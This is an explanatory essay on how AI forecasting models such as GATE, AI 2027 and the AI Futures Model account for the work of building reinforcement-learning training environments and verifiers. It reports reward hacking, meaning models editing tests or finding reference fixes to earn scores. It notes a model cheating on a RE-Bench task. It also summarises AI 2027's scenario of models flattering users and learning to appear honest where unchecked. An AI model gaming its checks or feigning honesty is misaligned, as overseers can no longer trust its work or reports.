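# How AI timeline and takeoff models of 2025–2026 treat the work of building training environments

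## Training environments and the forecasts that depend on them

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting it to make whatever led to high scores more likely. Since OpenAI released o1, which it trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, AI companies have used more and more computation for this kind of training and have widened the range of tasks. Each task needs a training environment, a setting where the model can act and receive a score. The verifier is the part of the environment that does the scoring, and it may be a set of software tests, a stored answer, or a grading rubric that another AI model applies. Engineers, outside contractors and, increasingly, AI models design the tasks, write the verifiers, and check that both teach the intended skill.

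Quantitative forecasts of AI progress are based mainly on inputs other than training environments, especially computation and research effort. A forecast that leaves environments out may put its dates too early if good ones are hard to make, but progress may instead become self-reinforcing if AI takes over building them. Which of these applies to a given forecast depends on what its equations and data already include.

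Definitions of "environment" vary. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI developers for the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, use "environment" only for the setting and call the prompt together with its grader a "task". Here "environment" means the setting, prompt and grader together.

### One repository, one bug

Suppose an open-source date library returned the wrong weekday for 29 February until a maintainer fixed it. The project's history now holds most of what a training environment needs: the code before and after the fix, and usually tests the maintainer added. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes how to turn such a history into a task. An AI agent, meaning a model that runs commands and edits files on its own, starts from the code before the fix, works out which other packages the code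 needs, and writes the steps that build and test it. The agent then packs everything into a container, a sealed set of files and system software that runs the same way on any machine. The container holds a problem statement, the old code, the maintainer's fix as a reference solution, and the verifier.

Reflection runs the verifier once on the old code, where it must fail, and once on the fixed code, where it must pass. Tests that passed before the change must still pass. *SERA* (2026) explains that SWE-bench, a benchmark that draws its tasks from real GitHub issues, uses the same rule to count a task as solved. In the date library, the test for 29 February must go from failing to passing, while the test results for every other day must stay the same.

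During training, the model is given the bug report and the old code, but not the fix or the tests that determine its score. It reads files, runs programs, makes edits and submits a patch, which is a list of its changes. Reflection applies the patch in a separate container and runs the hidden tests there. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang et al., 2026) formally defines a task as a problem statement, a repository and a verifier. The reward r is 1 if the verifier accepts the final state of the repository and 0 otherwise. This reward is the only feedback the model gets on an attempt. In Reflection's run, the median attempt took 12 minutes, and about 2% took more than an hour.

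A single score gives the model little to learn from, so it tries to fix the same bug many times. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports batches of 16 tasks with 64 attempts at each. The training algorithm compares the attempts at each task with one another. In the version Du and colleagues use, attempt i receives an "advantage"

A_i = (r_i − m) / (s + δ)

where m is the group's mean reward, s its standard deviation, and δ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If 16 of 64 attempts fix the weekday bug, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43. Each success then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and the update makes the text and commands of the successful attempts more likely. If all 64 succeed, or all 64 fail, every advantage is zero and the computation spent on the group teaches the model nothing.

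### Where the labor goes

Most candidate tasks never reach training. Reflection gathered several million from open-source collections, vendors and its own pipelines, and kept nearly one million. Some candidates are unsuitable as written. A bug report may give away the solution or depend on a discussion thread that the model cannot open. A model also learns less from a pool of a given size if too many of the tasks are variants of one change. Reflection repaired task descriptions where it could and discarded tasks with defects it could not fix.

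Building a training environment is hard partly because old code often fails to install. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes raising the success rate for constructing working environments from 16.5% to 57.2% by reducing the trial and error in installing dependencies and starting tests. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) calls manual construction time-consuming and labor-intensive, and describes letting an agent try repeatedly and bringing in people only where execution fails. Environments that aren't built from code repositories cost more. Barber and Denain cite about $20,000 for a working replica of a website, and one of their interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack.

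A verifier can accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones. For example, tests that check only 29 February 2024 would accept a patch that hard-codes the answer for that day, while tests that require a function name that isn't in the bug report would reject sound patches. Reflection assigned a separate AI judge to each error. One looks for reasonable solutions that the tests would reject and, where practical, builds and runs one. The other writes down what the bug report requires before it looks at the hidden tests, then tries to construct incomplete solutions that pass them.

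Checking for loopholes overlaps with this but goes further, because a model under training searches for them. It may edit the tests or find the maintainer's fix in the project's later history. This is called reward hacking, where the model earns the score without doing the work. Reflection removed later history from its containers and had a judge examine the patches that passed. Flagged patches received no credit for correctness. The company had to revise the judge's rubric during the run as the model discovered new tricks. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one founder told them that checking for it takes "many many iterations".

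Difficulty matters because of the zero-advantage problem. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Pass rates depend on the model, so a stock of environments becomes less useful as models improve. The weekday bug that one model learned from is trivial for its successor. Reflection dropped tasks that a reference model solved reliably, and added a harder set of software tasks when its run was 83% complete. Builders therefore have to keep producing environments just to maintain the supply of useful tasks, and a forecast that counts environments should count only those that current models can still learn from.

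Barber and Denain report that a typical task costs $200 to $2,000 to build, and in rare cases $20,000. They compare this with an estimate by Mechanize, an environment company, that training uses about $2,400 of computation per task, which is similar to the cost of labor. Total spending on computation is much larger than total spending on environments. According to The Information, Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025, while projections put OpenAI's research computation for 2026 at around $19 billion. Environments can still be scarce despite their small share of the budget. The interviewees said the difficulty was managing more and more task builders and checking their work, and one founder said that this alone held back the company's revenue.

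### What the forecasts compute

A timeline model estimates when AI will reach a stated milestone, usually as a probability distribution over dates. A takeoff model starts near that milestone and estimates how long AI will take to go from automating AI research to abilities far beyond the human range. The three forecasts discussed here do one or both.

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) is an economic model that Epoch AI released in March 2025. Ege Erdil initiated it and developed it with Andrei Potlogea, Tamay Besiroglu and others. In the model, investment buys computation, which yields AI that automates tasks, and the added output pays for more investment. Epoch AI presents the results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own predictions.

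AI 2027 is a narrative scenario that Kokotajlo and Lifland published in April 2025 with colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its numbers come from supplements, including *Timelines Forecast*, which Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) wrote with the forecasting organisation FutureSearch.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (end of December 2025) replaced those supplements with a single model of timelines and takeoff. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead revised it in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026).

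All three project progress using some form of effective compute, which is training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model) multiplied by software efficiency (the capability that each operation yields relative to a base year). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software efficiency by the computation saved, so it triples if better software lets a developer reach the same capability with a third of the computation. A developer that also doubles its training compute then has six times the effective compute. The essay's estimate of how fast software efficiency grows is very uncertain, with a best guess of about tenfold a year and an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

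To turn a projection of effective compute into a date, a forecaster must decide how much of it a given ability requires. One link between compute and ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. The evaluation group METR measures it on coding tasks. A forecaster can fit a curve to the growth of the time horizon, choose the horizon that would amount to the milestone, and find when the curve reaches it. Both the shape of the curve and the choice of horizon require considerable judgment. Partly for that reason, the AI Futures Project has also used two other links since August 2026, revenue and "coding uplift", the speedup that AI gives to software engineers.

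The milestones begin with coding. AI 2027 uses the superhuman coder (SC), an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding as well as its best engineer, but far faster and more cheaply. The full definition requires it to match what the company could do with 30 times as many coders, each as competent as its best one and working 30 times as fast. The AI Futures Model uses the somewhat weaker Automated Coder (AC), which can replace a company's entire coding staff. An AI meets this definition if the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work.

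Coding is only part of AI research, so the AI Futures Project also tracks research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from results. The project defines a Superhuman AI Researcher as an AI that can automate all AI research and development and whose taste matches the top human researcher's. The next milestone is an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive work (TED-AI, for "top-human-expert-dominating"). The last is artificial superintelligence, which exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. Progress through these later stages may accelerate because AI is improving its own software, even if the supply of computing hardware stays fixed. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion.

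### Four treatments of environment building

A forecast can omit environment building and treat capability as depending only on computation and algorithms, with no variable for the supply of tasks. Epoch AI's documentation describes GATE as most useful under the assumption that only more physical computation and better algorithms improve AI. If environments become scarce, the dates in such a forecast will be too early because they don't change in response, and the forecast can't be used to estimate the size of the error.

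Absorption counts environment building as part of either a trend in measured capability or the growth of software efficiency. Epoch AI's essay does this by counting better data, including environments, as software progress. Beren Millidge complained in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the usual name for this progress, "algorithmic progress", hides what drives it, and proposed modeling computation, algorithms and data separately. Forecasts that use absorption also do not adjust automatically when environments are scarce. But they assume that environments will keep improving as they did while the trend was forming. A critic can identify that assumption, and the forecaster can lower the slope if it stops being true.

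The AI Futures Model makes a strong version of this assumption. Its developers say it implicitly treats data progress as proportional to algorithmic progress, and Lifland guesses that modeling data explicitly would lengthen timelines a bit. The model also cannot predict a shortage of environments during takeoff, because it assumes that the data supply speeds up as automated researchers speed up algorithmic progress.

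A forecast can instead treat environments as a separate input that only humans supply. The natural choice is to make this input complementary, so that a shortage of it limits output even when the other inputs are plentiful. If a lab quadruples the computation for reinforcement learning but keeps the same set of tasks, the model makes four times as many attempts at the weekday bug and the others in the set, until it fixes them every time and the advantages fall to zero. In such a forecast, a shortage of environments delays the milestone. It also slows takeoff, because the people who build environments do not work ten times faster when AI research speeds up tenfold. The modeler has to estimate how quickly the builders' output can grow and how far extra computation can substitute for missing tasks.

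The last treatment keeps environments as a separate input but lets AI supply them too. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) gives a small example. Its pipeline took 914 candidate tasks in machine-learning research, debugged them automatically and kept the 555 that ran properly. The checking needed no human input, so the number of tasks grows with available computation rather than the budget for human labor. Under this treatment, a shortage of environments delays progress temporarily, then eases as AI gets better at building them. If AI can build good environments well before it can replace a coding staff, the date of the Automated Coder hardly moves, but if it learns to do so later, the delay is about as long as it would be if only humans built them.

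Progress could also speed up, since better models build better environments, which train better models. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), accepted that this loop could make progress faster than exponential. He expected it to build up gradually, because AI will help people make mediocre environments long before it makes good ones alone.

### Telling omission from absorption

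Models that omit environments and models that absorb them into a broader trend both lack a variable for environments in their equations. They differ in whether the trend the forecaster fitted already includes past growth in environments.

Recent time-horizon trends almost certainly already include the effect of better training environments. Replying to people who expected a jump in capability once AI companies obtained good environments, Greenblatt argued that better environments had already driven a substantial part of progress in late 2024 and 2025, and so were "already priced into the existing trend". A forecaster who extends that trend and then adds a bonus for better environments counts them twice. The labor of building environments is not by itself a reason to lower the forecast, since they were also laborious to build during the years used to fit the trend. The forecast needs adjusting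 only if growth in environments differs from past growth.

Forecasts that extrapolate METR's trend therefore depend heavily on which years they use. Kokotajlo noted in December 2025 that the trend had steepened since 2024, and thought a likely cause was that companies had begun scaling up reinforcement learning at an unsustainable pace. With his settings for the AI Futures Model and a purely exponential trend, the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder was 2034. Using a doubling time of about four months, which seemed typical of the newer period, moved it to 2030. Environments account for only part of that four-year difference, because compute and algorithms for reinforcement learning were also growing, but extrapolating from the newer period assumes that all three keep up their pace.

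It is less clear how far estimates of software efficiency account for environments. The definition includes them, but Epoch AI concedes in its essay that none of the estimates it collects fully captures improvements in post-training, the stage in which most reinforcement learning takes place, because there is too little public data on how much computation that stage uses. Older trends come from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from text. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* combined model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025 in small training runs, and found that better text had raised efficiency 12.0-fold and better designs 3.7-fold. That supports Millidge's point about the label. But the text was mostly filtered web pages and included no environments, so a growth rate that a forecaster takes from pretraining includes the work of curating text but not the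 work of building environments.

Some numbers in these forecasts do not come from AI trends. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE bases its figure for the training compute needed for full automation on estimates of the human brain. Such estimates do not reflect past work on building training environments.

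## A model with no data input: Epoch AI's GATE

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the whole world economy. An imagined "social planner" makes every decision, dividing each year's output so that an average household is as well off as possible over time. Part of the output goes to consumption, part to ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, and the rest to AI, as spending on chips, hardware research or software research.

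Spending on chips adds to the stock of physical computation. Hardware research increases the number of operations new chips can perform per dollar, while software research makes each operation more effective on all chips, old and new. The planner splits the resulting effective compute between training AI and running it. Training widens the range of work tasks that AI can do, and running it supplies "digital workers" for those tasks. These workers raise output, which funds more investment.

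### From computation to automated work

The paper's first equation describes training:

dC_T/dt = D(t)

C_T is the size of the largest training run, counted in effective arithmetic operations, and t is time. D(t) is the effective compute that the planner gives to training at time t, so the largest run grows by whatever the planner adds. The model has only one training run, which never stops. Erdil and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that training budgets have grown exponentially, so the latest additions make up most of the total. They also point out that developers now train in many overlapping phases, including pretraining, reinforcement learning from human feedback and training on specialized tasks.

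All these phases count equally because computation is the only input on the right-hand side of the equation. A model that already fixes the weekday bug on every attempt learns nothing from another thousand attempts, but in GATE those attempts increase C_T as much as the same amount of computation used on a new, well-chosen task.

The second equation describes software efficiency:

(dS/dt) / S = θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ

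S is software efficiency, which equals 1 at the start of 2025, and the left side is its growth rate. I is yearly spending on software research in dollars. The exponent λ sets how strongly extra spending speeds up growth, and φ sets how much harder further gains become as S rises. The constant θ scales the result to match the initial growth rate. By default, according to Epoch AI's documentation, λ is 0.14 and initial spending of $5 billion yields growth of 70% a year. With λ this small, doubling the spending speeds up growth by only about 10%, and doubling the growth rate at a given S takes about 140 times the spending. Growth also slows as S approaches a ceiling, by default 10,000 times its starting value.

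A third function converts effective compute into automation. AI can do 10% of the economy's tasks at the start, and that share stays flat until effective compute passes a threshold. The share then rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute until AI can do every task. By default, full automation takes 10^36.5 effective operations, compared with 5 × 10^25 in the largest run at the start of 2025. The default threshold works out to about 10^30.6 effective operations, and each tenfold increase after that automates roughly another 15% of all tasks.

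The planner doesn't need to train to 10^36.5, because letting a model run longer on hard tasks makes up for some missing training. At the default settings, this reduces the required training run by a factor of about 300, to 10^34, which is still about 200 million times the largest run of early 2025. Better software can contribute a factor of at most 10,000, and the remaining factor of 20,000 has to come from physical computation.

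### Where environment building could go

Erdil and colleagues describe software progress as better algorithms and model designs, and say that GATE leaves out the availability and quality of data. By that description, spending on building training environments appears nowhere in the model. The documentation defines software research more broadly, including "using higher quality data" alongside better algorithms. An environment could then count as better data, and spending on it would be part of I.

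Even on the wider reading, environments cannot run short in GATE. Suppose that AI companies add $1 billion for environments to the initial $5 billion of research spending. Research spending rises by a fifth, and software efficiency grows by about 71.8% a year instead of 70%. If every environment builder then quits and the companies spend the same billion on algorithm researchers, growth remains at 71.8%, because the equation includes only total research spending. If the companies save the billion instead, growth falls back to 70%, a loss of less than two percentage points.

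The equation fits environments badly in two other ways. First, S multiplies all effective compute, including the part that runs finished models. In GATE, a better test for the weekday bug would therefore increase the number of digital workers that existing chips can run, although in reality it mainly affects what the model learns. Second, S never falls, whereas a stock of environments becomes less useful for training as models learn to solve the tasks. The exponent φ only makes the next gain in S harder.

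GATE does represent supply problems elsewhere. Expanding the stock of chips quickly is expensive in the model, and Erdil and colleagues base the timescale partly on data showing that chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. Extra spending on software research has diminishing returns, but it takes effect at once. The environment companies that Barber and Denain interviewed had trouble managing more builders and checking their work, which is the kind of obstacle to rapid expansion that GATE includes for chips.

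GATE treats inputs as complementary only in the production of goods and services, where a shortage of labor for some tasks limits total output. In an example from the documentation, an unlimited supply of labor for a third of the tasks raises output only 2.25-fold, because the other two-thirds still limit it. GATE has no similar link between computation and the tasks on which a developer trains a model.

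GATE has no data variable, and its starting values, which could have captured the past contribution of environments, include little of it. The $5 billion estimate covers the salaries of 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each and excludes purchases of environments. The 70% growth rate draws on studies of image classifiers and language models published between 2020 and 2024, before the expansion of reinforcement learning environments. The requirement of 10^36.5 is based on the biological estimates in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines. GATE therefore mostly omits environment building, although the documentation's definition of software research could include it.

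### What the paper concedes

Erdil and colleagues discuss the gap under the heading "Failure to incorporate data production". They write that their model leaves out the availability, cost and quality of data, and could therefore produce "overly optimistic automation timelines" if data became too scarce or too poor to support further progress while computation remained abundant. They cite projections that developers will exhaust the public stock of training text, and they expect the problem to be worst for complex tasks that require physical experiments or action in the real world, where data is expensive to gather.

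The passage discusses collecting and curating data and doesn't mention verifiers or reward hacking. Its argument still applies to environments, since they too cost money, vary in quality and can run short while chips are plentiful. Erdil and colleagues suggest that a future version could include data "as a complementary input alongside compute", though this would complicate the model. Their conclusion lists this among four directions for further work, and they would apply the limit to the period before AI reaches human-level performance. Adding a similar term for environments would also make it possible to calculate the delay caused by a shortage of them.

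Leaving out data probably makes GATE's dates earlier than they would be with a data variable, but this doesn't show that they are too early overall, because other parts of the model may make them too late. In GATE, software efficiency grows by 70% a year, which is slower than even the low end, twofold a year, of the estimate in Epoch AI's later essay on software progress. Erdil and colleagues also warn that a single measure of effective compute blurs the difference between making existing abilities cheaper and making new ones possible, so automation could reach important thresholds earlier or later than the model predicts. Good environments often make new abilities possible by teaching a model something that it could not do before.

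### AI labor enters research only as money

AI could take over environment building in GATE only if AI does research in the model. The AI Futures Project describes GATE as dividing AI research and development into many tasks, which AI can automate one by one. The amount of research then depends on the share of tasks automated and on the computation available for experiments and for running AI researchers.

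That description doesn't match GATE's equations. In their section on technological progress, Erdil and colleagues say they use total research spending as the input to avoid tracking human and AI labor separately. In GATE, AI automates tasks in the general economy. Effective compute goes only to training and running the digital workers who produce output, not to experiments or AI researchers. AI contributes to research indirectly, when digital workers raise world output and the planner spends some of the increase on research.

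This route is weak. If world output rises tenfold and the planner keeps the same share for software research, software efficiency grows only about 38% faster at a given S. λ is small partly because of how little extra research labor extra money is assumed to buy. Erdil and colleagues multiply an estimated return to research labor of 0.4, taken mainly from data on the chess program Stockfish, by a factor of 0.35 for how far extra money translates into extra research labor. If AI could do research, a dollar would buy more and more of it as AI became cheaper and more capable, but GATE keeps the conversion factor fixed throughout a simulation. Erdil and colleagues say that the approach can accommodate more automated research, and a user can set a higher λ at the start, but λ does not change as AI becomes able to do more.

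GATE developers Potlogea and Ho (2025) write in *AI and explosive growth redux* that a software intelligence explosion, as usually described, is not possible in GATE. Software efficiency could increase by several orders of magnitude within a year only if the entire economy grew at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000% a year. They add that AI researchers have criticized the model as far too conservative for this reason. GATE therefore cannot represent a shortage of human environment builders or AI builders relieving that shortage.

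The AI Futures Project's description does fit an older model that it discusses together with GATE, the Full Takeoff Model, which Davidson (2023) presented in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations, according to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. In the model, AI automates hardware and software research task by task. Davidson measured takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. With his best-guess settings, takeoff lasts about 12 years if only human investment drives it, and about five if AI also automates research and the wider economy. Across many simulations with varied settings, the median is about three years, with full automation around 2043. The AI Futures Project gives 2040 for Davidson's settings, and the late 2020s or early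 2030s once newer data on computation and algorithms replaces his. Davidson listed as one limitation that the model covers software and computation "but not data/environments". This omission matters more than in GATE because research accelerates as AI takes it over, and the model does not require the supply of environments to keep up.

### What the 2034 date depends on

The AI Futures Project reports that GATE, with its median settings, predicts artificial general intelligence in 2034. In GATE this corresponds to AI that can do every task in the economy, a much more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. GATE has no milestones for coding or research taste, so its date is not directly comparable with the coding dates in AI 2027 or the AI Futures Model. It is also of little use for forecasting progress beyond human ability. Epoch AI warns in the documentation that GATE is likely to predict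 poorly near and after full automation, when the planner stops training because there are no more tasks to automate.

The date also depends on investment that nobody has made. In GATE's default simulation, the optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, almost a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho contrast this with the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data center project, and say they cannot fully explain the difference. They also consider the default prediction of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

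Two optional features make the model's planner more cautious. One reduces the returns to research, to reflect benefits that investors cannot capture, and the other makes the planner uncertain how much work AI will ever automate. With both on, initial AI investment is still about 15% of world output. Epoch AI advises against precise readings. In its 2025 announcement of *GATE*, it says only that even conservative settings consistently give enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

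Because investment is so high, physical computation grows far faster in the simulation than it has in reality. For the 2034 date, GATE implicitly assumes that environment builders can expand their output at a similar pace, as they would have to for all that computation to be useful in training.

### Settings that could stand in for a data limit

When Epoch AI released GATE, it said it planned to address the more important limitations in the following months. GATE's documentation still contains no variable for data. A user who wants to test a data limit in the playground, the interactive version of the model, has to approximate it with other settings.

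| Setting | Default | Change that imitates scarce environments | What the change gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute needed for full automation | 10^36.5 effective operations | Raise it, since each operation teaches less | The penalty is the same however many environments developers build |
| Range of compute over which automation rises (the "FLOP gap fraction") | 55% | Widen it, so that later tasks need much more compute | On its own, this makes automation start earlier |
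| Returns to software research | 1.25 | Lower them, so that progress becomes harder sooner | It slows work on algorithms as well |
| Maximum software efficiency | 10,000 | Lower it | The limit never eases |
| Largest share of tasks that AI can automate | 100% | Cap it, for example at 80% | AI never learns the remaining tasks |

The first two settings are best changed together. Widening the range without changing the requirement for full automation lowers the threshold at which automation begins, the opposite of a shortage's effect. Suppose the hardest tasks need ten times as much computation because good environments for them are rare, while the easy tasks need no more. The user would raise the requirement from 10^36.5 to 10^37.5 and the range from 55% to about 59%, which leaves the starting threshold unchanged. According to the documentation, these two settings and the returns to research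 affect the results most, so even a rough approximation of a shortage could move the date considerably.

These settings all stay fixed throughout the simulation. A real shortage might appear when reinforcement learning expands faster than the supply of tasks, and ease when companies train more builders or AI learns to write reliable verifiers. To imitate that, a user would have to run GATE several times with different settings and decide outside the model when one set of conditions replaces another.

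## AI 2027: environments in the story, none in the calculation

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose successive models take over AI research. Unlike the planner in GATE, which can buy only computation and research, OpenBrain also makes, buys and filters training material. By March 2027, its automated coders are producing new training environments. The forecasts published alongside the story have no variable for any of this work.

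### Who builds the training material

In January 2027, OpenBrain is training a model called Agent-2 with the help of its predecessor, Agent-1. Much of the training data is synthetic, meaning that AI models produced it. OpenBrain filters this data for quality, for instance by rejection sampling, in which a model generates many answers and the company keeps only those that pass a check.

OpenBrain also pays people billions of dollars to record themselves solving long tasks. AI 2027 calculates in a footnote that roughly 20,000 full-time equivalents, working 2,000 hours a year at $100 an hour, cost $4 billion a year. That is a tenth of what OpenBrain spends on computation in 2026. The recordings show Agent-2 how people work but don't score its own attempts, so they aren't training environments.

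The environments in AI 2027 appear as an "ever-expanding suite of diverse difficult tasks", including video games, coding challenges and research tasks, on which Agent-2 trains almost continuously. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't say who builds the suite. Since Agent-1 helps with this stage of training in general, people and AI presumably share the work. Games have scores and coding challenges usually come with tests, but someone has to design a verifier for research tasks.

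By March, copies of Agent-2 fill three huge datacenters and make synthetic data day and night, while two more datacenters update the model. Agent-2 also helps OpenBrain improve a method called iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification uses extra computation to get better work from a model, by letting it think longer or by running many copies and keeping the best results. Distillation then trains a new model to reach the same results with less computation. If a model fixes the weekday bug only after hours of trial and error, this method could produce a successor that fixes it at once.

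The method depends on knowing which results are good. Early versions worked on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check. By this point in the story, models can judge more subjective things, such as the quality of a piece of work, well enough for the method to succeed on many other tasks. AI therefore does much of the verifier's job. AI 2027 assumes this ability and gives no trend for estimating when it will arrive.

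The resulting model, Agent-3, is a superhuman coder, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Because coding is now automated, the company "can quickly churn out high-quality training environments" for skills in which Agent-3 is still weak, including research taste and coordination among many copies. Earlier environments gave a model some processors and instructions for experiments, and graded it as if it were a machine-learning engineer. The new ones give a thousand copies a few hundred processors, an internet connection and a set of research challenges, and award more points for more impressive progress.

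Automated coding explains only part of this. Agent-3 can write the software that connects the copies and records their results, but scoring the research requires research taste, the skill that the environment is supposed to teach. Running the environment also takes a lot of computing power. If OpenBrain ran 64 attempts at each challenge, as in the Nemotron-Cascade 2 training run, and gave each attempt 300 processors, a single challenge would occupy 19,200 processors, a number that faster coding would do little to reduce.

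In April, human researchers try to make Agent-3 honest. They succeed on well-defined machine-learning tasks, where they can tell honest answers from dishonest ones and train the model to give the honest ones. On philosophical questions, it still tells users what they want to hear. Its successor, Agent-4, trains in newer environments, where copies of Agent-3 and Agent-4 score its work, and it learns to appear honest where nobody can check.

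In the story, unreliable verifiers mainly make the AI untrustworthy and hardly slow its progress in research. This is possible, but using a verifier that rewards research for looking impressive would also be a poor way to train an AI to do research.

### How the story and the forecasts fit together

The passage about environments did not come from a calculation. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland said that the team did most of its work on computation early and used the figures in the story. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later. By then, moving the story's dates would have taken a lot of rewriting, so the team made few changes. The takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, but otherwise these two supplements mainly explain the team's reasoning.

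The choice of 2027 comes from Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in 2024. As Lifland recalled, Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except "long-horizon agency", which means making progress on tasks with many steps, noticing mistakes and changing approach when needed. He thought developers had done little training on this, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training might be enough.

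That view assumes that developers can find or build enough long tasks to use the extra computation on, so the original date implicitly depended on the supply of environments. Once METR had published its time-horizon measurements, the team could extrapolate a trend and no longer needed to consider what the models would train on.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

The first of two methods in the timelines supplement extrapolates METR's trend to the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland and Jurkovic start from 15 minutes, the length of tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, completed 80% of the time. Jurkovic's median estimate of the required horizon is 1.5 months. Lifland's is ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years.

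Lifland's figure is less extreme than it looks. He thinks six months would be enough on real work, and he sets a higher requirement for METR's tasks partly because they give clearer feedback than real projects do.

Both forecasters expect the horizon to double every 4.5 months at first. Lifland gives a 45% probability that this pace stays constant, 45% that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that each takes 10% longer.

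The shape of the curve matters a great deal. Counting a work year as 2,000 hours, as Lifland and Jurkovic do, ten years is 20,000 hours. Going from a quarter of an hour to 20,000 hours takes

n = log₂(20,000 / 0.25) ≈ 16.3 doublings.

At a constant 4.5 months each, they take about 73 months, which runs from March 2025 to the spring of 2031. If each doubling is 10% shorter, the total is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 ≈ 37 months,

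so the horizon reaches ten years in the spring of 2028. On this curve it becomes infinite after 45 months. With doublings that lengthen by 10%, the same journey takes about 14 years.

These figures leave out several adjustments. Lifland and Jurkovic add a median of four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtract 1.2 months because companies have better models internally than they release. They also account for AI speeding up research before it reaches the milestone. Lifland's median from the full simulation was August 2027, and Jurkovic's was also in 2027. In May 2025 Lifland revised his to February 2029, mainly to account for diminishing returns to software research.

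None of the parameters describes environments, but the doubling time reflects past work on them. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 4.5 months as a compromise between the seven-month doubling time in METR's data since 2019 and the 3.5-month doubling time since 2024. They mention scaled-up agency training as a possible reason for the faster pace. The research speedup then applies to all software progress, including whatever part comes from better environments, so the forecast implicitly includes AI's help in building them, although the forecasters never estimate how much it contributes.

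The slowing trend comes closest to representing a shortage. In a footnote, Lifland and Jurkovic suggest that progress might slow because each longer horizon requires a large amount of training on tasks of that length. If so, developers would need month-long tasks to teach month-long work, and then year-long tasks. The forecasters give this trend only a 10% probability, and the calculation does not link it to the number of people or AI models building tasks.

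### Benchmarks, gaps and feedback loops

The second method begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring. Human experts' median score after eight hours was 0.66, and the best AI result at the time was about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic consider the benchmark exhausted at a score of 1.5, roughly what the best human could achieve. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reaches 1.5 in 2026. They dropped two of the seven tasks, one because it was too easy to solve by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it, so even the forecast's starting point depends on good verifiers.

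An AI that saturates RE-Bench still isn't a superhuman coder. The forecasters list the gaps that would remain and estimate how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, it would take to close each one. Their median estimates follow.

| Gap | What the AI must learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
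| Engineering complexity | Work on very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | Do the exact work of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run many copies, each 30 times as fast as people | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

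Lifland's medians add up to about 43 months and FutureSearch's to about 75, although adding medians only roughly gives the median of the total. The simulation then shortens the total to account for AI speeding up research along the way. Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, Jurkovic's was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032. In May 2025, Lifland moved his to March 2030.

In December 2025 the forecasters reported a coding error that had exaggerated the speedup. In their example, research halfway to the milestone should have run at 1.87 times its normal pace, but the code used 3.06. The error moved the median by about nine months. The AI Futures Project's later model puts full coding automation about three to five years later, in large part because of weaker speedups before full automation.

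The feedback-loops gap is the closest to environment building because it concerns tests. An AI that has closed this gap could receive a complaint that "some dates look wrong", find the weekday bug and fix it without a test to run. This is a skill the model learns, whereas an environment builder's tests are used to train it. Closing the gap could require many new environments, since a model can't easily learn to handle vague assignments unless its verifier can judge the results. The forecasters did not estimate how many would be needed or say who would make them.

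Their reasoning is almost entirely about performance. Lifland started with how far results on RE-Bench fall when an AI can't make many attempts and submit the best. He scaled that up for work that is much harder to evaluate, then down because an AI would already have learned some of the skill from very large coding projects. His 80% interval runs from 0.8 to 45 months.

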